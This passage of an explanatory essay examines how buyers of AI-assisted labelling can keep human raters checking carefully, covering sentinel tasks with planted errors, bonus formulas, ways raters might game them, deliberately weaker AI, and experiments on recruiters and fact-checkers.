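Theorem 4.1 gives the effort that a rater will choose on every task, since they can't tell the sentinel tasks from the others. If raters value every extra dollar equally, effort rises until

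ρ × b × q′(e) = c′(e)

Here q′(e) and c′(e) are how fast the correction probability and the cost rise with effort. The AI's error rate doesn't appear in the formula. In the example, making 5% of tasks sentinels and paying a $10 bonus sustains effort of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. Raters catch half of the planted mistakes, so the expected bonus is 0.05 × $10 × 0.5 = 25 cents a task, whether the AI is wrong 10% of the time or 0.1%.

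Yin and colleagues also work out which bonus gives a buyer the most precise estimate for its money. With these formulas for effort and cost, the best bonus in dollars is the square root of the base pay per task in dollars, divided by the share of sentinel tasks. If the base pay is 25 cents and 5% of tasks are sentinels, the best bonus is $10. Raters would then earn an average of 50 cents a task, and the buyer would also have to pay for making the sentinel tasks.

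The cost per task no longer rises as the AI improves, but the cost per useful correction still does. At an error rate of 10%, the bonuses come to about $5 for each real mistake that raters fix, and at 1%, about $53. At 1%, the buyer planted about 84% of the wrong answers that raters see, and learns nothing new about the tasks when raters find them.

### Tests without real raters

Yin and colleagues tested the method on surveys and measurements. In one test, they used a Pew Research Center survey to estimate how many people approved of Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's messages after the 2020 American election. A model predicted everyone's answer from details such as age and gender, raters checked some of the predictions, and the estimate was adjusted for the mistakes they found. Another test measured the link between two properties of proteins, and a third used Californian incomes.

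The sentinel method reached the same precision as three other methods that paid raters enough to sustain effort of 0.8, but it needed about 80% less money on the election survey and about 70% less on the protein data.

All the raters were simulated. They caught mistakes at exactly the rate the formulas predicted, so the savings show what would happen if people behaved like the model. In one further test, the raters responded only 25–75% as strongly to the bonus as the buyer expected. In another, they thought ordinary tasks were 20% less likely to be sentinels than the buyer had planned. The method still did better than the others, but these simulations don't show that the bonus would make real raters check more carefully.

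Sentinel tasks could be useful even if they don't change anyone's behaviour, because they measure what share of mistakes raters miss. If raters catch 60% of the planted mistakes and correct three real ones in 100 ordinary tasks, the buyer can estimate that those 100 tasks contained five real mistakes and that two remain. This works only if the planted mistakes are as hard to spot as the real ones.

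### Sentinel tasks in preference comparisons

In the model, a rater who makes no effort submits the AI's answer. But a preference comparison has only two possible answers, so a rater can also submit the opposite of the AI's suggestion without reading anything. A rater who does this on every comparison wins every sentinel bonus and earns 50 cents a task, twice what a rater earns at an effort of 0.5.

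A buyer would notice a rater who always disagreed with the AI, but might not notice one who reversed 32% of its suggestions at random, because careful raters in the running example disagree with it that often. The random rater would earn 16 cents a task with no effort, while a rater who put in effort of 0.5 would earn only 12.5 cents after the cost of that effort.

The buyer can fix this by adding ordinary gold questions, on which the AI's suggestion is right, and paying the same bonus for them. If these make up another 5% of the tasks, a rater who always copies the AI's suggestion and one who always reverses it each earn 50 cents. A rater who chooses effort of 0.5 earns 75 cents, or 62.5 cents after the cost of effort. The payment still doesn't depend on the AI's error rate, but the buyer now pays three times as much in bonuses.

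As with ordinary gold questions, comparisons with a known correct choice tend to be easy. If the AI recommends the obviously worse answer, raters could reject it at a glance and accept every other suggestion unchecked. On a closer pair, a careful rater might prefer the answer the buyer considers wrong. Yin and colleagues describe a similar problem with numerical labels, where a small planted error may look acceptable and a large one may be obvious.

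If raters learn to recognise planted mistakes, they will put less effort into everything else. Their effort on an ordinary-looking task depends on how likely they think it is to be a sentinel. If that likelihood falls from 5% to 1%, effort in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.1. If raters can identify every sentinel before doing any work, effort falls to zero. Two-way comparisons have one advantage here. Correcting a bad suggestion takes a single click, so nearly all of the effort goes into checking, which is what the buyer wants to reward.

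A planted suggestion with a persuasive explanation could also mislead a rater who did the work, as seems to have happened to some of the assisted raters in Shi and colleagues' study. Raters misled this way would lose the bonus even though they hadn't shirked. Others might become so suspicious that they reject good suggestions.

The method is weakest against a chatbot that the rater consults in secret, because altering the suggestion shown to the rater doesn't change the other chatbot's answer. If that chatbot is right 80% of the time, a rater who copies it will win 80% of the sentinel bonuses, or 40 cents a task in the example where only sentinel tasks pay a bonus. A rater who puts in effort of 0.5 earns 25 cents, so the buyer would be paying raters more to copy a second AI than to check the first. A buyer who shows raters no AI output can't use the method, because there is no suggestion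 to alter.

The buyer could instead look for comparisons that chatbots get wrong without any tampering. Models share many mistakes, so several of the chatbots that raters are likely to use might get some of the same comparisons wrong. But a trusted person would have to determine the right answers, and the next version of a chatbot might no longer make those mistakes. Yin and colleagues also warn that adding hard tasks can make the data less representative of the tasks the buyer cares about.

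### Choosing a worse AI on purpose

Before chatbots were common, economists had suggested deliberately using a weaker AI. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) describes an employer who wants to find the best of several projects. An AI finds it with probability E. An employee can also search, and finds a project worth a fraction α of the best one to the employer. The employee cares about which project goes ahead but gets no bonus for the result.

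If the AI has the final say, the employee's search matters only when the AI fails, so a better AI gives the employee less reason to search. In the simplest version of the model, the employee succeeds with probability 1 − E, and the employer's expected payoff, as a share of the best project's value, is

E + (1 − E)² × α

If α is 0.8, an employer with no AI gets a payoff of 0.80, because the employee makes full effort. An AI that succeeds 37.5% of the time lowers the payoff to 0.69, because the employee searches less and the AI often fails. The employer does better with an AI than without one only if the AI succeeds more than 75% of the time. At a 95% success rate, the payoff is 0.95.

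The argument for a weaker AI applies when the best available AI is mediocre. Under the same economic model, an employer should use an AI that is almost always right and give it the final say. Athey and colleagues also describe an "antagonistic AI", which the employer biases towards projects the employee dislikes so that the employee will work to avoid them. That wouldn't motivate a rater who doesn't care which chatbot answer wins.

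Using a worse AI is also a clumsy way to get raters to check. In the earlier example, raising the error rate from 1% to 6% would cut the reward needed for effort of 0.5 from $50 to $8.33 per right answer. But raters would miss half of the extra mistakes, and those would end up in the data. Sentinel tasks give raters a similar reason to check, and the buyer already knows the right answers to the tasks it has spoiled, so it can correct any mistakes they miss.

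Alex Moehring, an economist who has studied radiologists, gives a different reason for choosing a weaker AI. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes his finding that people count evidence twice because they forget that the AI is often looking at the same evidence they are. In some cases, a slightly less accurate AI could lead to better joint decisions if it draws on information the person doesn't have.

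Bastani and Cachon advise making the AI's failures predictable, so that people know when to check. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, the AI was wrong on 12.3% of all sentences but on 39.5% of those where it was least confident. Under the formula e = R × p, sustaining effort of 0.5 would take a reward of $4.07 per right answer if people checked every sentence, and $1.27 if they checked only the uncertain ones. Sending people only the uncertain items therefore reduces both the number of tasks and the cost per task, provided the AI's confidence is a good guide to its mistakes.

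### Do people work less when the AI is better?

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua), the best-known field experiment on this question, hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical ability, so there was a right answer about who deserved an interview. Some recruiters worked without AI. The others received recommendations from an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85%, or almost always, and they knew roughly how accurate their AI was. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, which averaged about $40, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

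| AI help | Share of recommendations followed | Seconds per application | Correct interview decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.2 | 72.3% |
| Right 75% of the time | 53% | about 30 | about 75% |
| Right 85% of the time | 74% | about 19 | about 74% |
| Almost always right | 85% | about 19 | about 85% |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 10 seconds longer on each application than those with the better one, a difference very unlikely to be chance, but they didn't click on significantly more of the applicant's details. Their interview decisions were about one percentage point more accurate, which could easily be chance (p = 0.5). They had a clearer advantage on a ten-point score that also took their confidence into account, but that advantage was only just statistically significant.

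Recruiters with the better AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, although the paper's title suggests that a good AI makes people stop paying attention. Those with the weaker AI worked longer than everyone else. Dell'Acqua found that experienced recruiters accounted for much of that group's improvement.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters with the 85% AI would have been far more accurate if they had followed it. He also notes that the instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. Recruiters were told that the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". Any of these words could have affected how hard people worked. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the difference in time.

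In a larger online experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, had 1,501 people each judge whether 30 statements were true, and paid them for accuracy. People saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when GPT-4o was certain it was true than when it gave the statement a 50% chance. Some of this may be because the statements GPT-4o was certain about were also easier for people.

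The loss of effort did little harm. People who saw the AI's probabilities were right 73.5% of the time, and Agarwal and colleagues predicted that without the probabilities people would be right only 67.3% of the time. Making the AI's assessments vaguer to keep people working would have lowered accuracy, although Athey and colleagues' model and Dell'Acqua's experiment had suggested that it might not.

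The best design let the AI decide the statements it was confident about and sent people the rest, with a predicted accuracy of 75.1%. Hiding the AI's probabilities on the statements sent to people lowered the predicted accuracy only to 74.8%, and a second experiment found no significant difference between the two designs. A buyer could therefore hide the AI's answer, so that raters have nothing on the screen to copy, and lose almost no accuracy. The researchers estimated that with the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol in place of GPT-4o, the best design would still send some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.
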